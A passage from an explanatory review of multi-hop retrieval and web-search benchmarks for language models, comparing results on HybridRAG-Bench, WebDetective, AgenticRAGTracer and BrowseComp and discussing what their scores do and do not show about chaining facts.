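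You et al. also found the opposite defect. A MuSiQue question asks for the spouse of the performer of "Green", an album by Steve Hillage. The expected answer is Miquette Giraudy, but the gold passage about her describes Hillage as her partner and never mentions a marriage, so a careful model might decline to answer. A reward based on the expected answer would then penalize the model for declining.

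### How much retrieval adds to memory

Lin and colleagues built HybridRAG-Bench from scientific preprints that appeared after the tested models' training cutoffs, to limit how often the models could answer from memory. A language model extracted a knowledge graph from papers on reinforcement learning, technology policy and bioinformatics. A program sampled paths through the graph, and a language model turned each path and its supporting text into a question. After automatic checks, 2,869 questions remained. The "difficult" multi-hop questions follow paths through entities with many links, where there are many distractors.

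These results are for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and are simple averages over the three fields. The systems ToG 2.0 and EvoReasoner search both the graph and the text.

| Correct answers (%) | Single-hop | Multi-hop | Difficult multi-hop | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought, no documents | 28.3 | 22.9 | 22.4 | 87.4 |
| Plain RAG | 52.3 | 37.2 | 25.0 | 37.5 |
| ToG 2.0 | 61.1 | 37.7 | 41.6 | 93.3 |
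| EvoReasoner | 72.2 | 59.1 | 52.9 | 87.6 |

Plain RAG, which searches once, added 24 points on questions that need one fact, 14 on multi-hop questions and less than 3 on the difficult ones, where facts were hardest to link. On the difficult bioinformatics questions, it did slightly worse than the model alone. The scores don't show whether the search missed the evidence or the model failed to combine it.

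The counterfactual questions ask how a result would change if, for example, a paper had used another method. The model could answer most of them without any documents, and plain RAG more than halved its score on them. These questions also inflate the overall accuracy without retrieval, which ranged from 22.8% to 43.6% depending on the model and field, so that accuracy is a poor measure of how much the models had memorized.

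EvoReasoner's lead calls for some caution because EvoReasoner comes from the same earlier paper as the program that built the benchmark's graph. The questions also come from paths in that graph, so any system that searches it is partly retracing how the questions were made, much as HippoRAG did on 2WikiMultihopQA.

### Questions without hints

Song and colleagues' WebDetective both removes the hints and controls the web. They began with simple questions that a single Wikipedia link could answer. They deleted that link, found the shortest remaining route through other pages, and hid the name of each entity on the route except on the page before it. For example, an agent can reach Graham Cornes, the father of Kane Cornes, only through Kane's brother Chad and Chad's stepmother Nicole. They kept only questions that a language model could not answer from memory, could answer with all the evidence,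 and could not answer if any piece was missing. People then checked the questions, leaving 200 that take two to four hops.

A chain of facts can make an answer likely without proving it. The husband of Chad's stepmother is very likely to be the father of Chad's brother Kane, but brothers can have different fathers. The test accepts other routes to the answer and facts the model remembers. A model counts as having enough evidence if the pages it visited, together with facts it can state when asked directly, cover the whole route, or if a language model can answer from the visited pages alone.

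Song and colleagues tested 25 models with up to 40 tool calls each. Of the cases with enough evidence, one of the two middle columns gives the share where the model did not use a fact it knew when asked directly, and the other gives the share where clutter from its own searches misled it.

| (%) | Enough evidence | Known fact not used | Misled by clutter | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 71.0 | 21.8 | 25.4 | 56.0 |
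| GPT-5 | 79.0 | 17.7 | 32.9 | 50.5 |
| Grok-4 | 74.0 | 23.7 | 27.7 | 50.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.0 | 27.0 | 31.1 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 72.5 | 63.5 | 19.3 | 21.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 |

GPT-5 had enough evidence for 79% of the questions but answered 50.5% correctly, so it failed on at least 28.5% of all questions despite having the evidence. These are composition failures, in which the model did not combine facts from its memory with facts in the prompt. GPT-OSS-120B answered more questions correctly than it had evidence for, so at least a third of its correct answers relied on guesses or on knowledge that the direct questions did not detect.

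Song and colleagues conclude that models fail more often by not using what they know than by being distracted, because the first type of failure is about 10 points more common on average across all 25 models. Weak models drive that average, and for the four strongest models in the table, distraction did more damage. Their proposed remedy, EvidenceLoop, stores each finding with its source and has a checker reject any claim the source does not support. With DeepSeek-R1 as the underlying model, it raised accuracy from 20.0% to 25.0%, or ten more correct answers out of 200 questions.

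Few models were good at declining to answer when evidence was missing. On a measure of this ability, where 100 is perfect, GPT-5 scored 8.9 and o3-Pro 9.4. Doubao-1.6-Flash scored highest, at 54.0, but answered only 13.5% of the questions correctly.

### Chains that stop early or run on

AgenticRAGTracer, a set of 1,305 questions by You and colleagues, is designed to show at which hop a search agent fails. Many of the questions belong to families that grow one hop at a time. One family starts with the type of church that stood in Amherst, Victoria, by 1857 (Wesleyan). Later questions ask for the theology associated with that church (Arminianism), the theologian behind it (Jacobus Arminius), and the city where he gave certain sermons (Amsterdam). You and colleagues discarded questions that a language model could answer from memory or with one document missing, and three people reviewed each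 remaining question.

They ran 13 models in the same ReAct-style loop, including Search-R1 and ReSearch. This table covers chain questions only, and the last two columns give the average number of steps on four-hop questions:

| | Exact match, 2 hops (%) | 3 hops | 4 hops | Steps when right | Steps when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.4 | 33.3 | 22.6 | 4.48 | 8.25 |
| o4-mini | 47.8 | 41.4 | 21.4 | 4.72 | 7.78 |
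| Grok-4 | 41.7 | 34.2 | 20.2 | 4.69 | 6.95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.7 | 16.2 | 4.8 | 4.17 | 2.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.7 | 7.2 | 2.4 | 5.00 | 3.66 |
| Search-R1 | 25.5 | 11.7 | 6.0 | 4.17 | 4.50 |
| ReSearch | 28.2 | 17.1 | 4.8 | 4.00 | 4.06 |

Exact match can mark a correct answer wrong because of its wording. When a language model graded the answers and accepted other wordings, GPT-5 got 70.0% of two-hop questions and 39.3% of four-hop questions right. The four-hop score is still below the 49% (70% × 70%) that compounding errors alone would predict.

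When models answered four-hop questions correctly, they took between four and five steps. When they answered incorrectly, GPT-5 took about eight steps and DeepSeek-R1 took fewer than three. You et al. interpret this as a failure to match the number of steps to the structure of the question. DeepSeek-R1's runs were too short to look up all four facts, so stopping early probably did cause many of its errors. GPT-5's long runs are harder to interpret, because it is reasonable for a model to keep searching when it hasn't found a fact, so the extra steps may result from the failure rather than cause it. The averages for correct answers also rest on few cases, since the percentages are consistent with a set of 84 questions, of which DeepSeek-R1 got about six right even by the more lenient measure.

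Training to search made little difference on these chains. Search-R1 scored 6.0% on four-hop questions and its untrained counterpart scored 2.4%, which would be five correct answers against two. On two-hop comparisons, Search-R1 did worse than the untrained model by the lenient measure, 65.4% against 70.5%. You et al. ran it in their own loop, without the prompt it was trained on, which may have lowered its scores. Even so, a general skill at linking facts should have held up better under a different prompt.

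In one failed run, every search worked but the chain of steps still went wrong. The question was about the region around the city of the team against which the kicker Kai Forbath made his sixth career game-winner. The model found Forbath, but the second step in its plan searched for the opponent in his first professional game. This gave Minnesota instead of Atlanta, so the later steps found the right region for the wrong city. The question had given every step, so in Song and colleagues' terms it was full of hints, but the model still failed to follow one of them.

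### What the highest search scores measure

Current models do far better on BrowseComp, the best-known test of web search. In a June 2026 table that draws on the laboratories' own documents (R&D World, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team of agents, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 84.4%. Claude Fable 5, the version for general use, has the same weights and effectively the same score, except when a safety filter passes a task to an older model. OpenAI has since released a stronger model, *GPT-6 Astra*, which its announcement describes as state of the art at browsing.

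These scores show that models can find obscure facts on the open web, which systems in 2025 did much less well, but they are weaker evidence about chaining. Song and colleagues put BrowseComp among the tests that identify the target only by a set of attributes, like the question about the radio presenter. An agent can search for the most distinctive attribute, list the candidates and check each one. Checking a single attribute may still require a short chain, since the agent must identify a man's wife before it can find out whether she stood for parliament. But the agent can check the attributes in any order, and a mistake on one shows up when the candidate fails another. In a chain such as the one to Amsterdam, an error at the second hop produces a plausible answer.

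The gain from using several agents can be read the same way. Using several agents cut Mythos 5's error rate from 12.0% to 6.7%, as one would expect if they divided up the candidates, but more computation and more independent attempts could also explain the drop. Scores on the open web are harder to interpret because an agent can reach an answer by many routes and the score records only whether the answer is correct. Memory may help as well, since BrowseComp's questions date from 2025 and Lin and colleagues' experiment shows how much a later training cutoff can raise scores on a fixed set of questions.

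The tests that do follow the chain cover older models. The newest models tested by Song and colleagues and by You and colleagues date from 2025. Mythos 5 would very probably beat GPT-5 on WebDetective, but its BrowseComp score can't be used to estimate by how much. On WebDetective, GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B gathered enough evidence for 79.0% and 72.5% of the questions, but one of them answered more than twice as many correctly as the other.
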